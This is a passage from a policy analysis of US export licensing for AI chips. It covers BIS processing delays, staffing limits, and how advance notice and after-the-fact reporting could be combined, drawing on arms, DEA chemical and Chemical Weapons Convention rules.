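Critics usually compare 2025 with 2023. Senator Elizabeth Warren did so in a July 2026 letter (Senate Banking Committee, 2026) that blamed BIS's current leaders. But if the 2024 figure of 60 days is right, nearly all of the increase in the official average came before those leaders took over. Warren's letter also asked BIS for its missing 2024 annual report, so the 60-day figure comes from what BIS later said about that year.

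An average can also hide very long waits. Suppose BIS closes 90 of 100 applications in 30 days each and the other ten after a year. The average is about 64 days, although no applicant waited close to 64 days. While the ten are still open, the average for completed applications is only 30 days. The official figure is therefore consistent with exporters' reports of much longer waits.

CSIS surveyed technology exporters between January and March 2026 for *Delays and Uncertainty in the Export Licensing Process*. Of those who answered, 56% said their reviews averaged more than 180 days, and a third reported averages of 300 days or more. Only 22% reported averages within the 90-day legal limit. The median was 210 days for exporters whose main markets included China and 135 days for the others.

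The survey had only 31 substantive responses, and CSIS distributed it through trade associations that want faster licensing. Exporters with bad experiences may also have been more likely to reply. The direction of the survey's findings is still believable, because other figures agree with it. The Semiconductor Industry Association found that its members' licences for exports to allies such as Canada and Japan took an average of 76 days in the first half of 2025, according to a Bloomberg article republished by TTNews as *AI Chip Export Drive Stalls Inside Commerce Department*. In August 2026, exporters told the US-China Business Council about applications that had been pending for one to two years, and most said that comparable licences used to take one to three months (*Stagnated US export licensing regime eroding competitiveness with China*, 2026).

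The reported causes of the delays include a pause in licensing in early 2025. Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Bombarded With Questions, Export Licensing Backlog Amid Policy Review* (2025) described a backlog by 20 February, and Bloomberg's sources said the pause was still in effect in March. BIS also lost 101 employees, or 19% of its staff, after 2024. Bloomberg's sources said at least 15 of them were licensing officers. Congress has since raised the bureau's budget, but most of the new money is for enforcement staff, who don't process licences.

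Several people told Bloomberg that Jeffrey Kessler, who runs BIS, also insisted on being able to review and veto nearly every licence. BIS handles more than a hundred a day. A person familiar with the bureau's operations denied that closer control had caused a backlog, and attributed the fall in processed licences partly to a 15% drop in applications and a government shutdown.

BIS's *Procedures for processing license applications* already requires the bureau to resolve every application, or refer it to the president, within 90 days of registration, but a missed deadline doesn't allow the exporter to ship. *Meeks, Issa Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Address Historic Backlog*, from House Foreign Affairs Committee Democrats, describes an April 2026 bill that would direct BIS to decide within 90 days and would order an audit of its reviews. The bill would also require BIS to report median times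 and the number of applications on hold, which would reveal long waits that an average hides.

### When the government shuts down

During the 43-day federal government shutdown in late 2025, BIS processed only urgent license applications, such as those for exports supporting American and allied military operations, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Export License Processing Focusing on National Security, Safety*. The exporters' association AAEI noted that the shutdown plan exempted almost 70% of BIS employees, but ordinary licensing wasn't among the work they were to continue.

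According to International Trade Insights (2025), the committee that reviews foreign investment suspended all its deadlines during the shutdown. BIS's 25-day notice for chips has a similar provision. If BIS had registered a notice on 30 September 2025, its answer would normally have been due on 25 October, but excluding the shutdown would have moved the deadline to 7 December, 68 days after registration. For an ordinary licence, it hardly mattered whether the 90-day clock kept running, because the exporter couldn't ship without an answer either way.

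A government shutdown delays export license applications even after it ends. After the 35-day shutdown of 2018–19, new applications had to wait behind those that had sat idle, and BIS could promise only to take applications in the order received, according to FreightWaves' *Patience tried by export license backlog*.

### Complaints and replies

Companies complain about the unpredictability of licensing delays as much as their length. The Semiconductor Industry Association told the Commerce Department that the delays "undermine U.S. competitiveness". In the CSIS survey, 54% of respondents had lost business because of licensing delays and 42% had paid to hold inventory. Three quarters of those who gave a figure had more than $10 million in exports held up, and one had $600 million. Respondents who knew about foreign systems said most allied governments finished their reviews within 60 days.

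A company can plan around a fixed wait, and 85% of the respondents said they already allowed for licensing delays in their sales schedules. But if a review might take 30 days or 300, the buyer doesn't know when to have the building and electricity ready. Some exporters had stopped pursuing certain sales, and figures for average delay don't include those sales.

Nvidia had a similar problem with the H20. In July 2025, it said officials had assured it of a licence to sell the chip in China. The logistics site JCtrans later reported that BIS still hadn't issued any licences, which put billions of dollars in orders at risk.

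BIS replies that earlier reviews were too lenient. It says the previous administration granted more than 2,100 licences for companies on the Entity List, while BIS granted only 16 new ones in the last nine months of 2025. On this view, licensing is slower partly because reviews are more careful.

That defence works only if officials use the extra time to review applications. Several CSIS respondents said that applications for China seemed to sit at the final approval stage until BIS's leaders settled their policy. An application at that stage has already been reviewed, so officials learn nothing more about the buyer from the delay.

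Many supporters of strict controls don't defend the delays. Warren complained in the same letter that BIS was too slow with licences and too lenient with China. Gregory Allen of CSIS told Bloomberg that failing to invest in BIS was "penny-wise and pound-foolish". IAPS doubts that BIS can verify what exporters tell it about supply and demand. A waiting period delays the sale for no benefit if officials can't check anything during it.

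The Chinese government can also hold up a sale, and a shorter American waiting period wouldn't prevent that delay. House records show that BIS approved more than 879,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for China between December 2025 and May 2026, but the entries are marked as not shipped, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026). Tang and Tran describe reports that the Chinese government approves imports selectively and sometimes requires buyers to purchase domestic chips as well.

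### How many notices could officials read?

The number of notices depends mostly on how large a shipment must be to require one. Suppose sellers export a million AI chips a year to the countries a rule covers, slightly more than the 900,000 H200-class chips that IAPS estimated could go to China under the January policy. At eight chips per server, that is 125,000 servers. If only shipments of 100 servers or more require a notice, sellers would file at most 1,250 notices a year.

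BIS doesn't publish how many hours its staff spend on a review, but its staffing gives a rough upper limit on the average. Export Administration, the unit that handles licences, had a budget for 218 people, and BIS processed about 38,000 applications in fiscal 2023. At 1,800 working hours a year each, that is about ten staff hours per application. The true average is probably lower, since many of those people write rules. But a review of an AI chip buyer could easily take longer than average, and the figure excludes time spent by other agencies.

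| Smallest shipment needing a notice | Most notices a year | Staff needed at 10 hours each | Staff needed at 40 hours each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 server | 125,000 | About 690 | About 2,800 |
| 10 servers | 12,500 | About 70 | About 280 |
| 100 servers | 1,250 | About 7 | About 28 |
| 1,000 servers | 125 | Fewer than 1 | About 3 |

If the threshold were one server, handling the notices would take more people than BIS employs. A threshold of 100 servers would produce about 24 notices a week, a manageable workload close to that of the 1998 computer rule.

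The actual number of notices could be much lower. BIS expected its January 2026 policy to bring only 100 more licence applications a year. If those had covered all 900,000 chips, each would have averaged 9,000 chips, or about $270 million. But resales would add notices for the same servers. Export Compliance Daily's *New BIS Chip FAQs Tackle Advanced Computing Notification, US Persons Controls* also reports that BIS expects several exporters to file for the same chip, because a clearance covers only the exporter that applied for it.

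BIS could do far more desk reviews than visits to buyers. It completed 1,840 checks on buyers and goods in fiscal 2025, but only 54 took place before a licence decision. If it devoted all 54 to AI chips, it could visit the buyer for about one in 23 notices.

### How a queue grows

Even a small shortage of staff can cause a long delay. Suppose 24 notices arrive each week and officials can read 20. After a year, about 208 notices are waiting, which is more than ten weeks' work.

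If sellers need an answer before they ship, a seller who files at that point waits about 73 days instead of 25, and one who files a year later waits nearly five months. If sellers can ship once the waiting period ends without an answer, nobody waits more than 25 days. But after about 18 weeks, the wait for review is longer than the waiting period, and from then on one notice in six expires unread. Officials who read notices in order of arrival would also reach the other five on roughly their last day, with no time to ask the buyer anything. They would do better to sort notices by risk on arrival and let the safest ones expire.

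A shutdown can also create a long backlog at an office that normally keeps up. If officials could read 26 notices a week, two more than arrive, a 43-day shutdown would leave about 150 unread notices, which would take almost a year and a half to clear. BIS last drew up a long-term workforce plan in 2016, according to Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Needs Better Communication About Export Licenses With Other Agencies* (2025), so it is poorly placed to predict staffing shortages of this kind.

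### What a later report costs

After-the-fact reporting doesn't delay a sale. The exemption for American-owned buyers in BIS's November 2026 rule shows how much money this can save. Suppose two companies in Johor each order $50 million worth of servers that are already in stock. The American-owned company can receive them immediately. If its local competitor needs a licence and waits BIS's 2025 average of 62 days, the delay costs about $3.4 million at the assumed rates.

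If a sale is reported only afterwards, officials might object once the buyer has paid for the servers and installed them. They might ask for the servers back, which would leave the buyer with an empty data centre. They might also conclude that the sale broke the rules. The EAR forbid anyone to service, finance or resell an item knowing that it was involved in a violation, so the manufacturer would have to stop repairing the servers, and the buyer might be unable to sell them.

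Under the November rule, data centres that already supply large amounts of computing power to companies headquartered in China have 90 days to obtain a licence or "face future export restrictions", according to the law firm Morrison Foerster. They must have the licence, not just have applied for it, by 17 February 2027. An operator that applied on the first day would miss the deadline if BIS took as long as most of the CSIS respondents reported. Morrison Foerster also calls some of BIS's assertions about the legality of earlier deployments contestable, so operators who thought they had bought their chips lawfully may have to argue about it years later.

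A buyer can compare the risk of a later objection with the cost of waiting. If an objection would cost the buyer the whole $50 million, a 2.7% chance of one has the same expected cost as holding finished servers for 25 days. If BIS could give a reliable answer during a twelve-week order time, the buyer would have reason to want one even if the chance of an objection were far smaller.

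## Can the two timings be combined, and where should the line fall?

Many laws require advance notice of some transactions and a later report of others, and some require both for the same transaction. For AI chips, advance notice best suits large sales to new foreign buyers, because officials have something to check and the factory often needs weeks to build the servers anyway. A prompt report is enough for most small resales, moves between an owner's buildings, and urgent repairs. Reports also make the notices more useful, because officials can't tell that a buyer has split a large order into small ones unless somebody reports the small ones.

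### Three laws that use both timings

American companies that make or export arms must register with the State Department. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Registration of Manufacturers and Exporters* requires a registered company to give 60 days' notice before it sells all or any part of itself to a foreign buyer. The company must report other important changes, such as a new director or the indictment of a senior officer, within five days. It can report smaller changes when it renews its registration each year. Arms brokers face similar deadlines, according to a State Department notice in the Federal Register.

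A sale to a foreign buyer requires both filings. If a German company is due to take over an American one on 1 June, the American company must send the notice by 2 April and report the change of ownership by 6 June. The notice gives State Department officials time to decide whether to use their powers over arms licences, though it doesn't let them veto the sale. After a takeover, the new company must also list the licences it wants to keep using, and any licence it leaves out becomes invalid. An honest owner therefore has a good reason to file even if nobody is checking.

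The Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA) sets its deadlines by quantity and by the customer's history. It regulates chemicals, such as acetone, that have industrial uses but can also help make illegal drugs. The June 2026 text of the Code of Federal Regulations' *Importation and Exportation of List I and List II Chemicals* requires an exporter shipping a set quantity or more to file a declaration 15 days before customs releases the goods. If the buyer is a regular customer, three business days are enough. Either way, the exporter has 30 days after release to report what it actually shipped.

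Suppose an exporter files a declaration on 1 March for a new customer. Customs can release the goods on 16 March if DEA has issued a transaction number, and the report is then due by 15 April. If DEA doesn't object within the 15 days, the customer becomes a regular one and its next order needs only three business days' notice. To ship more than it declared, or to somebody else, the exporter must update the declaration and wait again. DEA can suspend a shipment on evidence that somebody may divert it, but it must give its reasons in writing, and the exporter can ask for a hearing.

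The Chemical Weapons Convention sets deadlines by how dangerous a chemical is. Schedule 1 lists nerve agents and other chemicals with very few peaceful uses. Under the convention's *Regime for Schedule 1 Chemicals and Facilities Related to Such Chemicals*, the sending and receiving countries must both notify the treaty's secretariat 30 days before almost any transfer, however small. They must list the transfer again in a yearly declaration. American companies must notify the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) 45 days ahead, according to its *General Information and Overview of the Chemical Weapons Convention Regulations (CWCR)*, so the government has 15 days to pass the notice on.

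The rules are looser for Schedule 2, which includes chemicals with more industrial uses. The Chemical Weapons Convention's *Regime for Schedule 2 Chemicals and Facilities Related to Such Chemicals* requires no notice of individual transfers. Countries declare their total imports and exports within 90 days after the year ends, so a shipment on 2 January may not appear in any declaration for almost 15 months. That delay would be far too long for AI chips, but it is more tolerable for these chemicals because they may go only to countries that have joined the treaty, where inspectors can visit the larger plants.

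### Which transfers should need notice?

The simplest trigger for a chip notice is the number of servers, which is easy to count, but computing power is a better guide to what a buyer could do with them. At present the two measures can give similar results. BIS's November 2026 rule applies to data centres that supply Chinese-owned companies with a combined processing performance of more than 12 million, according to Morrison Foerster. That is about 760 H100s, or 95 eight-chip servers, which is close to CNAS's proposed threshold of 100 servers. If BIS published a score for each chip model, sellers could calculate the total by multiplying the score by the number of chips.

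A rule can also have separate thresholds for notices and reports. A plant handling Schedule 2 chemicals must declare its activity at one tenth of the quantity that makes it subject to inspection. Similarly, BIS could require a report on sales of ten servers or more and advance notice of sales of 100 or more. Officials would then have records of far more of the market than they had to review in advance. A buyer who wanted 500 servers without any filing would have to split the order into 56 parts, compared with six if the only threshold were 100.

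Drafters must also decide whether the destination or the buyer matters more. Customs officers can check a destination more easily than they can find out who owns a company. In a rule published in the Federal Register (2024), BIS split its licence exception for mid-tier chips in two by destination. Sellers must notify BIS when they use the NAC exception, which covers China and similar countries, but not when they use the other exception, which covers a different group. A new chip rule would also need an ownership test, as NAC has, because a Chinese company could take delivery in another country.

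New customers deserve more scrutiny than established ones because they usually have less to lose and officials have less of a record to examine. DEA, for example, asks how long the relationship has lasted, how many orders the customer placed in the past 12 months and, if known, what it uses the chemicals for.

Changes of owner and changes of location also need different treatment. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, exporting and importing countries' yearly declarations often did not match, and in 2008 the treaty's members agreed to define an import as a physical movement, according to the World Trade Organization. A chip rule that covered only one kind of change would miss the other, but reports can cover both with little extra effort. Advance notice is harder to justify when only the location changes, because the same owner remains responsible for the chips.

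A Chinese company could also buy the Malaysian company that owns the servers. The servers would stay where they are and still belong to the same Malaysian company. CNAS's draft would require a report after some mergers. The arms rule is a better model here because it requires notice before control of the company passes to a foreign buyer.

### What should happen during the wait?

The length of the wait should depend on what officials need to do. They can look up a company in an afternoon, but may need weeks to arrange a visit. A takeover usually takes months to complete, so the 60 days in the arms rule may add no delay. A chip notice filed well before the servers are built may also add no delay. For finished servers, even a 15-day wait would cost about 1.6% of their value, at the rates assumed earlier.

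DEA starts counting when the exporter files a complete declaration, while BIS starts when it registers a notice. DEA's approach is fairer to exporters, because a slow office doesn't automatically lengthen the 15 days. But the exporter can't ship without a transaction number, so officials have to acknowledge the declaration by issuing one. With that number, the exporter can ship once the 15 days are over unless DEA objects. For chemicals only passing through the United States, DEA's silence alone counts as approval.

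For most chip notices, silence should probably count as consent too, since a backlog at BIS would otherwise hold up every sale. A large sale to an unknown buyer is more dangerous, because a single mistake could send hundreds of servers to China. If BIS hadn't responded to one of these notices after 30 days, the wait could be extended by another 30, and only then would silence count as consent. Officials would get a second chance to read the notice, and sellers would still know the longest they might have to wait. If BIS wanted more information, it could tell the seller what was missing during the first 30 days, much as the merger agencies do with a second request.

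Some transfers are too urgent to wait out a notice period. The Chemical Weapons Convention waives its 30-day notice period for transfers of 5 milligrams or less of saxitoxin, a shellfish poison, for medical or diagnostic purposes. The countries involved must still notify the secretariat by the time of the transfer. An urgent route for chips could also be limited by quantity and purpose, with a short notice at dispatch and a full report a few days later.

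For regular deliveries, one notice could cover a whole series, as it does under NAC. NAC sets no expiry date, but a DEA declaration becomes void after 180 days. If a seller filed for 1,000 chips on 1 January and shipped 100 a month starting on 26 January, a 180-day limit would let it ship 600 before it had to file again. Officials could then review the buyer again before the last 400 left.

A second filing can confirm that the goods arrived. DEA importers must report both the quantity that customs released and the quantity that reached their premises. They must then report each onward sale within 30 days until they have accounted for the whole shipment. A chip distributor with the same duty would have to name the buyer of each batch instead of just writing "resale" on a form. DEA's exporters don't need confirmation of arrival from the foreign buyer. For exports, a chip rule would therefore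 do better to copy the paired reports for radioactive sources.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's existing reports are much less useful for this. Under its *Special Reporting and Notification*, exporters of certain sensitive goods report twice a year, and re-exports are exempt.

### Ways around the line

Suppose a smuggler wants 200 servers and the threshold for advance notice is 100. He sets up five companies, and each orders 40 servers from a different distributor, so no shipment, buyer or distributor reaches 100. Officials would detect the scheme only if they added up everything that linked buyers had bought over a period such as a year.

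The distributors can't do this, because each knows only about its own sales. The diffusion rule, which BIS formally rescinded in November 2026, relied on buyers to certify their own totals, and a smuggler would lie. BIS could add up the sales itself if distributors reported every sale of ten servers or more within a few days. It could look for buyers that shared an owner, a director, a delivery address or a bank account, and then tell distributors that any further sale to the group needed advance notice. In the example, this could stop the third order, which would take the total from 80 to 120, but it would fail if the smuggler placed all five orders in the same week.

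Common ownership is the most obvious link to look for, but the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has struggled to apply even that test. In 2025 it wrote a rule extending its restrictions to affiliates of listed companies, then suspended it that November. BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls* (2026) prolongs the suspension until 10 January 2027. Front companies may also have no common owner on paper, so shared addresses and payments would probably reveal more.

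Smugglers could also exploit trusted status. Under the DEA rules, a smuggler could place one order, wait 15 days and then get much larger orders through in three business days. He could instead buy a company that already had trusted status, or bribe someone who worked there. DEA can disqualify a regular customer, but only after it finds out that something is wrong.

BIS could make trusted status harder to abuse by tying it to a named site and a maximum quantity, and by making it expire every year. If the company changed hands, the status could lapse until BIS had vetted the new owner. None of this would stop a corrupt employee, so inspections would still matter. The Chemical Weapons Convention requires inspectors to choose Schedule 2 sites so that nobody can predict exactly when a site will be inspected, and the country concerned may get only 48 hours' notice. A company would find it much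 harder to prepare fake servers for an inspection like that than for an annual audit.

Thresholds also go out of date as chips improve. If a new chip has three times the performance of an H100, a threshold of 100 servers lets through three times as much computing power without notice. If the threshold is instead set at 12 million in processing performance, an order for just 32 of the new servers would reach it, and BIS might soon receive more notices than it could read.

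Congress could instead tell BIS to reset the threshold every January so that it would have covered, say, the 1,000 largest sales of the previous year. This would keep the workload steady and avoid the 180-day delays that hampered the computer rule. But the size of a sale relative to the market is a poor measure of danger. A cluster that can help design a weapon in 2026 will still be able to do so in 2030, even if a sale of that size no longer ranks among the 1,000 largest. BIS would therefore need the power to keep the threshold lower for particular countries or buyers.

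### Five transfers

The five examples below assume that a sale of 100 servers needs advance notice and a sale of ten needs a report afterwards. Where the law already requires a licence, the seller would need the licence instead of a notice.

Suppose a manufacturer sells 500 servers to a data-centre company founded last year, in a country where no licence is required. This sale should need 30 days' notice, with the automatic extension if BIS doesn't answer. Officials could check whether the buyer has the power to run the servers, about 5 megawatts excluding cooling. If the manufacturer filed when it took the order, even the extended wait would probably not delay delivery. Both companies would report the serial numbers on delivery.

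The manufacturer might reply that a serious smuggler will rent a real building, while an honest start-up will lose sales or chips to established rivals that face less scrutiny. Start-ups would be at a disadvantage, though the manufacturer could reduce it by reserving their chips while BIS reviews the notice. Smugglers could rent a building, but paying for 5 megawatts of capacity would make diversion less profitable.

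A repeat export to a known cloud company needs less scrutiny. If the company buys 300 servers a month for the same site, one notice could cover six months of deliveries, up to the number of servers the site can power. The seller and the buyer would report each delivery within five days.

A security official could object that regular customers can divert the most chips. For example, a shortcut based on past orders would have helped the buyer in the Super Micro case. The objection is strong, so the clearance should depend on the site's capacity and on surprise inspections, because a long purchase history shows only that the customer pays its bills.

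The resale of 150 used chips from one European company to another is the hardest of the five. At eight chips per server, that is about 19 servers, which is below CNAS's threshold but above a ten-server reporting threshold. Even a short wait could cause a spot-market sale to fall through, so the seller should check the buyer against BIS's records on the day of the sale, and both companies should report the sale within five days.

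But 150 chips is a large batch for a smuggler. CNAS estimates that the average vendor takes about nine months to sell that many. The chips could also reach China soon after the report arrived. These are good reasons to require advance approval for countries with a bad record of diversion, and the November 2026 rule already requires a licence for most such sales in five countries. Elsewhere, a report is probably the most that BIS could get from foreign resellers, and even that would require help from their governments.

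An owner that moves servers between two of its buildings in the same country should only have to report the move within five days, so that inspectors have the right address. Moves within one site could be exempt. The five-day deadline would let an owner explain an empty building by claiming to have moved the servers the day before, but an inspector could ask to see them at the new address straight away. Letting owners that move racks every week file one monthly list of small moves would spare them most of the paperwork.

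Replacements for failed boards should ship immediately, with a short notice at dispatch and a report within five days giving the serial numbers of the old and new boards. In June 2026, BIS said that its guidance on Chinese-owned buyers did not require genuine data-centre operators to stop servicing chips they already had, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS clarifies export licensing requirement for advanced computing items* (2026). That assurance doesn't by itself authorise the export of new boards, so immediate shipment would need its own legal basis.

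Smugglers could use "replacement" as a cover story, since the Gatekeeper group shipped just this kind of board. The urgent route should therefore have a limit based on the number of servers the buyer already has on record. With a limit of 1% a month, a data centre with 1,000 servers could receive ten boards, or 80 chips, each month without waiting, while a shell company with no servers on record could receive none. The buyer would also have to return the failed boards or prove that it had destroyed them. Otherwise, it could claim that working boards had failed and then sell them.
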